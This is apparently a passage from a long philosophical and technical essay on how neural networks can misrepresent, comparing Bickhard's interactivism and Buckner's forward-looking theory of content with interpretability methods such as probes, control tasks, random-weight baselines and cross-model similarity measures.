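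Unit u in the two-unit network fits this description, because nothing that happens after the network outputs a label depends on whether the label was right. On Bickhard's view, u has no content, so it means neither "horse" nor "horse or cow at night", and the ten wrong labels are errors only for the people who read them.

Suppose someone installs the network in a farm robot. When u is 1, the robot starts a saddling routine, which should end with a sensor registering that the strap is tight. One night it walks up to a cow, the strap will not close, and the expected reading never comes. The robot can detect this error and use it. But the error was in expecting saddling to work here, so the robot would have made no mistake if the saddle had fitted the cow.

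Bickhard calls the disjunction problem a red herring that arises only for those who equate content with whatever a state corresponds to. He regards it as a strength that an interactive representation does not single out one kind of thing. But interactivism does not explain why the robot's state is about horses, because it replaces that content with anticipated interaction.

A similar difficulty arises inside the system. For Bickhard, whether an anticipation is wrong depends on whether the system enters a certain internal state. If the strap sensor is stuck at "tight", the robot enters the right state whatever it does to the animal, so all its anticipations about saddling come true. The best defence is that a richer system would have other anticipations. The robot might expect the saddle to stay on when the animal walks, and this would soon fail. But this defence doesn't work for a system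 with only one anticipation.

### What a failed action can show

In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2008) requires only that a system be able to detect its errors "however fallibly and occasionally", so a particular error can go undetected. Suppose a frog sees a fly behind a pane of glass, but notices a hawk's shadow and jumps into the water before it snaps. Its anticipation of a meal was false because the snap would have failed, although the frog never found out. The system also need not do much with an error signal. In the simplest systems Bickhard describes, a failure affects only which part of the system runs next. He thinks the requirement should be this modest, because evolution is unlikely to have produced representation if its simplest form had been complicated.

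Bickhard says that when an action fails, the system learns only that at least one of the action's presuppositions is false. If the frog misses, the fly may have moved, there may be glass in the way, or the frog's tongue may be injured. Bickhard thinks no list of such conditions could be complete. Similarly, the robot's failure to fasten the strap does not show whether the animal was a cow, the horse stepped aside or the buckle broke. An engineer who wants to correct u's response to cows at night needs to know which of these happened.

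Bickhard answers that a system can learn without diagnosing its errors. Failure triggers trial changes to the system's organisation, and success leaves it as it is, so the system settles only when the failures stop. A species can similarly adapt without anyone working out why its members died. Bickhard accepts that a system can discover the reasons for its errors only provisionally, through further guesses that may also be wrong.

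This narrows his advantage over Millikan. He objects that, on her theory, a frog cannot compare the content of its state with what is there. On his own theory, the frog can tell that its anticipation as a whole was false, which her theory does not guarantee, but it cannot tell which of the conditions that make up the content failed to hold.

### Objects, numbers and the past

Most of what people think about is very different from a chance to eat. Bickhard responds that anticipations can form webs, since one action may make others possible. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, drop it or chew it, and each of these leaves the others available. These possibilities remain when the child leaves the room or puts the block in a box, because the child can go back or open the box, but they end if someone burns the block. Bickhard proposes that to represent an object, in the most basic sense,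 is to have a stable group of anticipations like this. He takes the idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget.

To explain how a system could represent numbers, Bickhard suggests that one part of it could interact with another. Suppose that one part tries an action three times before giving up. The number three is then a feature of how that part works. A second part could interact with the first as the first interacts with the world, and so detect this feature and form anticipations about it. A third part could do the same with the second, and so on without limit. Bickhard offers his accounts of objects and numbers as sketches, to show that interactivism does not obviously fail to explain how a system could represent them.

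The past is harder for Bickhard's approach to explain. He lists memory for events among the challenges, but discusses only objects and numbers in that paper. His approach works well for past things that still exist. Someone abroad can represent their living room as a place they could reach by plane, taxi and train. But nobody can interact with a block that burned last year. The claim that it was red might amount to an anticipation about what an old photograph would show. If no photograph or other trace exists, no interaction would turn out differently if the block had been blue, yet the claim still seems to be true or false. Bickhard allows for derived representations, such as Morse code, which get their content from other representations. But it is unclear how a state could derive content about an event from anticipations when none of them depends on that event.

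### Predictions about the world

Replacing internal outcomes with predictions about the world would keep Bickhard's emphasis on the future while recovering content such as "horse". A reader suggests this in a reply to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the dialogue between Wentworth and Petersen. On the reader's proposal, a neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If the observer expects a brown coat or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the response is mistaken.

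This gives a reason to prefer one reading over the other without considering the neuron's origin. The reader rejects functions as the source of error, because people can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never mattered to their ancestors' survival. But a prediction about a coat already has content, which itself needs explaining. Bickhard avoids this problem by making the anticipated outcome internal.

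Unit u again fails the test, because its network predicts nothing about the animal beyond a label. The dialogue contains a better case, a network that removes noise from images and restores a blurred cow as a horse. Its output includes a horse's ears and neck, which someone could compare with a clear photograph. The network can detect the mistake only if it receives that photograph.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, develops a theory of this kind in detail and names Bickhard as a precursor. According to Buckner, a state's content is whatever it would track better if learning from prediction errors changed it. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. From its experience of ducks, it expects quacking and feathers. When the decoy does not quack, the animal registers an error and may give more weight to quacking next time. Changes like this would make the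 state track ducks better, so the state was about ducks all along, even though a decoy could trigger it.

Buckner illustrates the process with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a network that predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. It has fewer units in the middle than at the input, so it cannot memorise everything. Its internal states have to be similar for inputs that predict the same things and different for inputs that predict different things. Over time, these states come to match groups of features that reliably occur together, such as those of a duck.

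Buckner argues that the animal can detect a present error without knowing the future content of its state, because each check involves only the simple features that the animal expects now. This is also why he excludes ordinary supervised training, in which someone who already knows the answer supplies it. The two-unit network learned from labels, so its training would not count.

Suppose instead that the network had learned to predict the next frame of a film, and that someone in the film often switched on a light. After u responded to a dark cow, the network would predict a horse, but the next frame would show a cow. Further training would probably make u respond less to dark cows. On Buckner's theory, u would therefore already mean "horse" while it was still making the mistake. If nobody ever switched on a light, and dark cows never looked or moved differently from dark horses, training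 would not push u to respond only to horses, and its content would be broader. A researcher could investigate this by continuing the training and watching how u changed.

Buckner wants the theory to be useful in this way. He describes a dispute over an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant rival could not see. One camp concludes that chimpanzees represent what others see. Another holds that they represent only the line from the rival's eyes to the food. After two decades, the camps agree about the data but not about what experiment would decide between them. A theory that ties content to how an animal corrects its errors at least indicates what further evidence to collect.

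Buckner's theory has two problems. First, the simple features that the animal checks, such as quacking, already have content, which Buckner traces to evolution or simpler kinds of learning, so his theory relies on the kind of correspondence that Bickhard rejects. Second, it is unclear what the theory implies about a network whose weights no longer change. We could ask how further training would alter the network, but then the ability to correct errors belongs to the researcher who restarts the training.

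### A smoke detector that corrects itself

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski gives four conditions that a state must meet to represent something through shared structure. The state must resemble its target in structure, guide the system's actions towards the target, and be able to do so without causal contact with it. The system must also be able to detect the errors the state produces. *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing* (Facchin, 2021) explains two ways of meeting this last condition. The system can receive feedback on whether its action succeeded, or it can compare the signal it should receive if the representation is correct with the signal that arrives. In both cases, failure is evidence that the representation was wrong, whereas Bickhard holds that being wrong consists of such failure.

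Facchin argues that something can meet all four conditions without representing anything. His example is a smoke detector that rings when smoke scatters a beam of light onto a sensor. Suppose fires in a building also produce heavy fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the detector on the ceiling. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm rings and then keeps it ringing for a while. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge matches the amount of fumes and controls the alarm without any contact with them.

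The engineer then adds a timer and a metal strip that bends when it gets hot. If the alarm starts and the strip doesn't bend within a set time, there was probably no fire, so the timer switches the alarm off and the device has corrected its own false alarm. Facchin concludes that the capacitor meets all four conditions, although it is plainly a battery that keeps the bell ringing. If these conditions were enough, representations would be almost everywhere, and calling something a representation would explain very little.

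Nothing in the smoke detector compares the charge with the fumes. The strip checks for a fire, and the timer cuts off the alarm whatever the charge is. To object on these grounds, one would need a stricter condition than Gładziejewski's, because he allows a system to detect errors by indirect signs. On Bickhard's theory, however, the smoke detector represents nothing, because it doesn't choose among actions by their expected outcomes.

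Facchin's other example is harder for Bickhard to dismiss. The engineer Simon Bovet built a robot with a separate small network for each sense and each means of movement. In each network, one group of units registered the current state of that sense or movement. A second group registered the state it should be in, given what the rest of the robot was doing. If the robot was moving forwards, the image from its camera should be expanding. A third group passed on the difference between the two states, and these differences drove the motors. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze by using a touch signal that indicated which way to turn. Facchin thinks that this robot also meets all four conditions and contains no representations. Yet it compares its current state with the state it should be in and acts on the difference, which is close to what Bickhard asks for.

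### What makes a failure an error

Physically, Bovet's robot passes on just a difference between two values. Calling this an error implies that the values should have matched, and a theory of error has to explain why they should have. Bickhard derives this standard from function. He cannot use the historical account of function, because the standard would then depend on a past that the system has no access to.

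Bickhard starts with a candle flame. A flame lasts only as long as it exchanges heat and matter with its surroundings, and its heat helps to maintain this exchange by keeping the wick hot enough to burn, melting more wax and drawing in fresh air. Bickhard says that a process serves a function if it helps the system it belongs to persist in this way. A flame can do only one thing, so it can't respond when the wax runs out. A bacterium can keep itself going in different ways as conditions change. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar is rising, and tumbles to a new direction when it is falling. Each choice presupposes that the surroundings are of the right kind, and Bickhard regards this as the simplest form of representing.

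A stopped heart serves no function in this sense, although it still has one. Bickhard explains this by how an organism's parts depend on one another. Blood can carry oxygen only if something in the heart's position pumps it, so the functioning of the rest of the body presupposes that the heart will pump.

Bickhard's main objection to historical functions uses a lion in place of Swampman. On the historical account, the heart of a lion that appeared by chance has no function, even though it works exactly like the heart of an identical lion in a zoo. Bickhard concludes that historical functions make no difference to what happens now. Supporters of the historical account can accept this, since they introduced functions to explain why hearts exist, not as an extra cause of their beating. The objection is stronger if functions are also meant to explain how an animal notices its mistakes. Bickhard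 also applies the objection to real organs, since the first useful form of any organ must have benefited its owner before there was any history of selection for that benefit.

Bickhard's account leaves it unclear whether machines can represent. He wants to understand how to build machines that really do, and in *Interactivism* he extends the evolution of representation to robots. But a computer keeps running because a power station supplies it with energy, much like his example of a vat of chemicals that keeps reacting only while pumps refill it. If only a system that contributes to its own persistence can make errors, most computers cannot be wrong about anything.

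A robot that recharged itself would be a better candidate. In Bovet's maze, the reward was battery charge, and a built-in gap between the actual and desired battery levels made the robot explore. Bickhard's earlier definition, from 1993, also counted effects that make new instances of the same organisation more likely. By that definition, a program that people copy because it works well might qualify, although its persistence would depend on their choices.

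One can also keep the criterion without the account of function. The criterion then requires only that a system contain an indication of the state it should reach, register whether it reaches that state, and change what it does next depending on the result. A researcher could look for this in any network, but would need another basis, such as the designer's purpose or the history of training, for claiming that a mismatch the system detects is an error.

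### Whether language models have norms of their own

Philosophers who study the connection between mind and life have applied similar reasoning to language models. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) say that an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. Its own activity neither produced it nor affects it, people supply its goals, and it usually responds only when someone writes to it. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

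Barandiaran and Almendros are discussing agency, so concluding that language models don't represent anything also requires Bickhard's premise that representation needs a standard that belongs to the system. Petersen makes a related point in the dialogue with Wentworth: a model that predicts text well has made no mistake by its own standard, even if the text is false.

The case is less clear when a model works as an agent. A model that writes a program and runs it receives the result as new input, and a failed test can change what it does next. If its internal states already included an expectation that the test would pass, it would have most of what Bickhard's mechanism requires, although the goal of writing a working program would still have come from the user.

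*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) is about consciousness, but it cites Bickhard, and its argument depends on where norms come from. Bishop and Nasuto think that something can matter to a system only if the system has a stake in its own survival, as a hungry animal does. Anticipation is not enough, because an AI network or even an economy can contain a predictive model that other agents built and maintain. A living cell, by contrast, makes and repairs its own parts. They cite a proof by the mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie that this kind of closed organisation does not come in degrees.

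The proof concerns which systems are closed in this sense. It doesn't show that closure is what turns a mismatch into an error, and a defender of machine representation would reject that premise. Bickhard describes degrees of autonomy, beginning with the flame, so he doesn't need such a sharp boundary, and he says that where one draws the line between the mental and the non-mental is arbitrary. A robot that kept itself charged could have a low place on his scale, but Bishop and Nasuto would exclude it.

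The disagreement limits what researchers can learn by looking inside a network. The same network, with the same weights and activations, could run in a data centre or in a robot that finds its own power. If a system needs a stake in its own persistence before it can be wrong, only the robot's copy could be wrong, and measuring internal states alone would not distinguish the two.

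## Decoding and correlation studies

Researchers usually study what a network represents by recording its internal states and looking for a match with some property of the input. They may train a probe to recover the property, collect the inputs that activate a unit, or compare the states of two networks. These methods do not change the network, so they cannot show whether it uses the information that researchers find. They can show how much information a state carries and how accessible it is, if researchers rule out the ways a probe can succeed without revealing much about the network.

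### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe for "horse", a researcher runs photographs of horses and cows through the network, records the values of one layer for each photograph, and labels each record with the correct animal. A linear probe has one weight for each unit in the layer. Training adjusts these weights so that the weighted sum of the units' values is above a threshold for as many horses as possible and below it for as many cows as possible.

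The researcher then tests the probe on examples it was not trained on. This matters because a layer can have thousands of units, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small set of photographs even if the layer carries no information about the labels.

The conclusion researchers can draw from a successful test depends on how new the test examples are. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, consider a decoder that uses brain activity to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. If it succeeds on new recordings for the same two pictures, this shows only that the brain area responds differently to them, as the retina also does. To show that the area separates cats from dogs, researchers have to test the decoder on different cats and dogs. Even then, the area might be responding to the shape of the ears or the eyes, and researchers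 would need artificial pictures with only some of these features to find out which.

A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which units carry the information. Suppose one unit carries a signal about the property mixed with noise, and its neighbour carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the neighbour's value to cancel the noise, so it gives a large weight to a unit that has no information about the property.

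### How much information a probe can prove

Most probes output a probability for each possible answer, and training reduces their cross-entropy loss. On a single example, this loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. A probe that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, while one that gives "horse" and "cow" a probability of ½ each has a loss of 1 bit.

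The average loss sets a lower limit on the information in the state. The mutual information between a property s and a state r is

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

where H(s|r), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about the property that remains for someone who knows the state. A probe with exactly the right probabilities would have an average loss of H(s|r). Any other probe has a higher loss, because wrong probabilities can only add to it. The average loss is therefore at least H(s|r), and so

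I(s; r) ≥ H(s) − average loss

With equal numbers of horses and cows, H(s) is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the state carries at least 0.8 bits of information about which animal is in the photograph. A probe would have this loss if it always gave the correct answer a probability of 0.87. In practice, this lower bound is an estimate, because researchers measure the loss on a limited number of test examples.

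The limit is only a minimum, because a poor probe can have a high loss even when the information is there. In the two-unit network, the best probe for u gives "horse" a probability of 5/6 when u is 1 and "cow" a probability of 1 when u is 0. Its average loss is 0.39 bits, so the limit is 0.61 bits, which is exactly the amount calculated earlier. An overconfident probe that output 0.99 instead of 5/6 would make the same ten mistakes, but its loss would be 0.67 bits, and we could conclude only that u carries at least 0.33 bits.

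A probe for v has no loss, so v carries the full bit. Anyone who looked for this network's horse unit by measuring information would therefore choose v over u and wrongly expect the network to recognise cows at night.

In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) recommend using an encoder to find out which of two features a state matches better. An encoder works in the opposite direction to a decoder, predicting the state from the feature. "Horse" predicts the value of u correctly for 90 of the 100 photographs and "horse or cow at night" for all 100, so the disjunction is the better match by this test, as it was by the measure of sensitivity.

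### Decoding from the retina

The data processing inequality implies that later layers of a network cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Suppose a probe recovers "horse" from the fifth layer. A more powerful probe could take the values of the fourth layer, compute the fifth from them as the network does, and then apply the first probe. Anything decodable from a later layer is therefore decodable from an earlier one, and ultimately from the pixels. In the two-unit network, the pixels determine v, so they carry the full bit about "horse".

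Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for cases where a researcher attributes a computation to an early stage when the probe actually performed it. The success of a probe with unlimited complexity therefore doesn't show what any particular layer contributes.

Later layers can put the information into a more convenient format. Ivanova and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes could separate kinds of object more easily at each deeper layer of image-recognition networks. Neuroscientists sometimes call information that a linear probe can easily extract "explicit". Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that researchers prefer linear probes because a single neuron receiving enough of the signals could do the same calculation.

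But a linear probe can also miss information that the network could easily use. For example, no weighted sum with a single threshold can detect when exactly one of two units is active, although a few units in the next layers could. Ivanova and colleagues note that most steps between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe does not accurately reproduce the processing that follows.

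They conclude that how powerful a probe should be depends on its purpose. A researcher can use the most powerful probe available to find out whether a language model's states contain any information about the sizes of objects. If the goal is to find out what the network itself could use, the probe should be able to compute exactly what the downstream part of the network can.

### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by learning the task from its own training examples, with little help from how the network organises the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech, using the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly given a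 part of speech that it kept in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Knowledge of grammar is useless for this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
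|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech about equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units predicts random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech.

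Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

If so, accuracy on the control task depends on the state as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite conclusion. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes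 to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. A probe that needs a lot of training or a complicated rule therefore gets a worse score, even if it ends up accurate.

Control tasks remain a common safeguard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them as a baseline. Researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a success above a failure. All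 50 of their main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) found a much larger contrast in small networks trained on tasks such as telling odd counts from even ones. On that task, the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Such a result rules out memorising as the explanation for the real probes' accuracy, but it does not show that the network uses the information. Unit v would pass the same test, because u and v take only three combinations of values between them, too few for any probe to memorise random labels for 100 photographs.

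### Properties that networks encode but do not need

Unit v is hypothetical, but trained networks also contain information that is irrelevant to their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one set of training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decisions. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both the past and the present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 82.9% of the time when the same type of network had trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

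Much of this information came from earlier training on other text, which had produced the list of numbers that the networks started with for each word. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these lists with random numbers, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% for the network that had seen only the past tense and 63.8% for the one trained on ordinary data. So a probe can detect results of earlier training that a network never needed for its present task. On a theory that ties content to function, the states might once have had the function of helping to model tense without having it now.

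But even the networks with random starting lists kept some information about tense. To test whether networks keep information that their task doesn't require, Ravichander and colleagues made up a task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random place after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained one. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information. Training probably leaves the information in place because it penalises only errors in the output, and keeping the information causes no errors when the network has units to spare.

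Ravichander and colleagues conclude that failing to decode a property can be more informative than succeeding, because a network cannot rely on information that is absent. This is right in principle, but a probe may also fail because it is the wrong kind for the format in which the information is stored. The researchers also defend probing for people who plan to use a network's states for a new task, since it helps them to know what the states contain, whether or not the network has used that information so far. For example, an engineer who discovered v could correct all ten of the network's mistakes by connecting v to the output.

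### Probing a network with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness.

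Researchers replaced the weights of BERT, a widely studied language model, with random ones, so that it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its states over the words of each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

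The probe's success probably had a different cause from the salmon result. Random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so a word like "terrible" still affects the network's states, and a probe can learn to detect the effect. If this explanation is right, the information is real but doesn't come from anything the network learned.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each result with what the same method finds in random versions of the network. If B is the number of random networks and b is the number that do at least as well as the trained one, then

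p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

estimates how often a random network would match the result. They used 20 random networks, for which the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a layer of the trained BERT therefore passes only if it beats all 20.

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the tone of a review much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. Much of what looks like learned knowledge in a standard probing study may therefore already be there before training. These results don't show that BERT learns nothing about tone, because later layers tended to outperform the random networks by more, and a test with only 20 random networks could easily miss a modest difference.

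Méloux and colleagues describe avoiding such false discoveries as "a very low bar". The two-unit network shows that a result can clear this bar and still mislead. Few random units would separate horses from cows perfectly, so v would look like a product of training. But no error signal could reach v's weights, so v separates the animals only because of its initial weights. A researcher who examined thousands of units and reported the best would often find one like v and could wrongly credit training, unless the comparison included the same search in the random networks.

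### Naming a unit by the inputs that activate it

A researcher can also start with a unit and look for the property. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that give the unit its highest values, and choose a label that covers them. Researchers use the same method to label the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each internal state of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list. They hope that each feature has a single meaning.

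A convincing label is weak evidence by itself. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which Heap and colleagues found features with apparently clear meanings in language models with random weights. A label also doesn't show that a unit matters to the network's performance. Researchers at DeepMind deleted units that responded to a single category, such as cats, and performance hardly changed, according to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018).

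A unit may represent one concept but sometimes misfire, as u may do. Wentworth and Petersen warned that such a unit can look like it represents two concepts. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and they now disagree about how many units are polysemantic.

The dispute began with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. One of its main examples is a unit in an early image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata and others presented it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the unit detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to fox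 faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its value the other way. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he later revised the essay to add that the unit does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature.

Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise this way, with a unit starting with one concept and extending to related ones during training. A unit in a language model might respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each unit's positive and negative values as separate "neuron poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two. In 2023, he and colleagues managed to interpret only 1.7% of units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models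 may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

The standard for success changed along with the tools, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures.

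Cammarata's account and Wentworth and Petersen's both explain how a unit with one concept can look as if it had several. In Cammarata's account, a broader concept covers the inputs that seemed unrelated, so the V-shape unit responds correctly to both cats and cars. In Wentworth and Petersen's account, the concept can be narrow and some of the responses are errors. Someone following Cammarata might label u "animal with a horse-like outline", if cows have that outline in the dark. This label is simple and covers all 60 photographs, so u would count as having one main job. But the network would still classify ten cows as horses. The activating inputs fit both accounts.

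Nanda's second worry is that we may be able to explain part of what a unit does without knowing whether the explanation is complete. The inputs that activate a unit most strongly are a small fraction of those it responds to, and its effect on the output depends on which other units are active.

### Comparing the representations of different models

Other correlation studies compare networks with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal states grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. If they are right, agreement between networks might be evidence about what the states represent.

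Single units in two networks have no natural pairing, so researchers compare how the networks arrange the same inputs. For example, they can feed pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, then measure how similar each model's states are for every pair of inputs. If the image model has similar states for a lion and a tiger but very different ones for a lion and a teapot, they check whether the language model does too. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all these similarities at once. Local measures list each input's nearest neighbours, often the nearest ten, and count how many appear on both models' lists.

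Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models get higher scores partly by chance. One cause is width, the number of values in a state. If two models have unrelated states of widths d₁ and d₂, and a researcher compares them on n inputs, the measured covariances between their values will not be exactly zero. Under simple assumptions, the sum of their squares is on average

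d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

The CKA score between unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to their width divided by the number of inputs. Local measures hardly have this problem. If we list each input's k nearest neighbours in two unrelated models, the expected overlap between the lists is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, whatever the models' width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%.

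The other cause is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare all of them and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 chance scores will be higher than the highest of 50.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, so that the picture of a lion might go with the caption for a teapot, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

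(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with text, much as Huh and colleagues had done. The correction reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the score no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models' representations became more similar in which inputs are close to one another, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. They present this as a refinement, since the original hypothesis implies it, and they claim only to have found little evidence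 for global convergence.

Landau and Keren, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even strong agreement would not show what the models represent. Similarity measures compare how states are arranged in two models, which does not determine the content of any state. Two copies of the two-unit network would agree perfectly about every photograph, including the ten photographs of cows that both misclassify as horses. Agreement can come from a shared reality, from shared mistakes, or from regularities in how people photograph and describe things. Landau and Keren do not object to the more modest claim that models develop similar useful structures.

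They also take Gröger and colleagues' result as a sign that the disjunction problem matters in practice, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. But chance similarity is a different problem. It shrinks as researchers add inputs, and shuffling corrects for what remains. The disjunction problem would persist even with unlimited data, because u matches "horse or cow at night" perfectly and not by accident.

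Landau and Keren suggest studying what states do for a model in particular tasks, rather than how similar they are in general. This would bring the research closer to meeting Williams's requirement that a system exploit the structure it shares with the world. Gröger and colleagues did not test whether the models exploit the neighbourhoods they found.

### Defining representation by what can be recovered

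*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2026) defines representation by decodability, rather than treating decodability as an imperfect sign of it. A readout π is a procedure that extracts a signal from states. Under this definition, a state h represents whatever π(h) is, regardless of what caused h.

This has an advantage over theories that identify content with causes. A sleeping person may dream of a dog when no dog is there to cause the dream. Neuroscientists have trained decoders on the brain activity of people looking at pictures while awake, then applied them to the same people's brain activity during sleep. If the decoder outputs "dog", it is natural to say that the activity represents a dog, as the definition of Onoo and colleagues implies.

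The definition also allows many different states to represent the same thing, and their experiments show how much those states can differ. They recorded the state that an image produced in a layer of VGG19, an image-recognition network, and added random noise to it. They then searched for an image whose state was as close as possible to the noisy one. In the network's lower layers, the noisy state could have a correlation of only 0.3 with the original state while the recovered image still had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original image. Some language models gave similar results with text, though GPT-2 did worse.

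Onoo and colleagues define a state's representation size as the amount of distortion it can undergo before recovery fails. Representation size was larger for images that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it misclassified, especially in later layers, though the researchers compared only eight images of each kind. It was zero for images of pure noise. These results are good evidence that networks preserve details redundantly while computing more abstract properties, so a late layer may still contain information that the task does not need.

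To account for misrepresentation, Onoo and colleagues add a reference that gives the true signal for each input. A state misrepresents if the readout gives a different signal from the reference. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that the system get at least two different signals right. When someone sees a rope and reports a snake, their brain state misrepresents, because the readout (their report) is "snake" and the reference is "rope". Visual illusions work in the same way. Onoo and colleagues say that a dream of a dog is not strictly a misrepresentation, but their definition seems to count it as one, because the readout is "dog" and the reference is "no stimulus".

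The more serious difficulty is that the definition lets the researcher choose the readout and the reference. For a cow at night, u is 1 and v is 0. If the readout is the network's own downstream part, this state represents a horse, which is an error. If the readout is a probe that uses v, the same state represents a cow, which is correct. If both the readout and the reference sort photographs into "horse or cow at night" and "cow by day", the state represents "horse or cow at night", which is also correct. The disjunction problem therefore remains, as a question about which readout to use.

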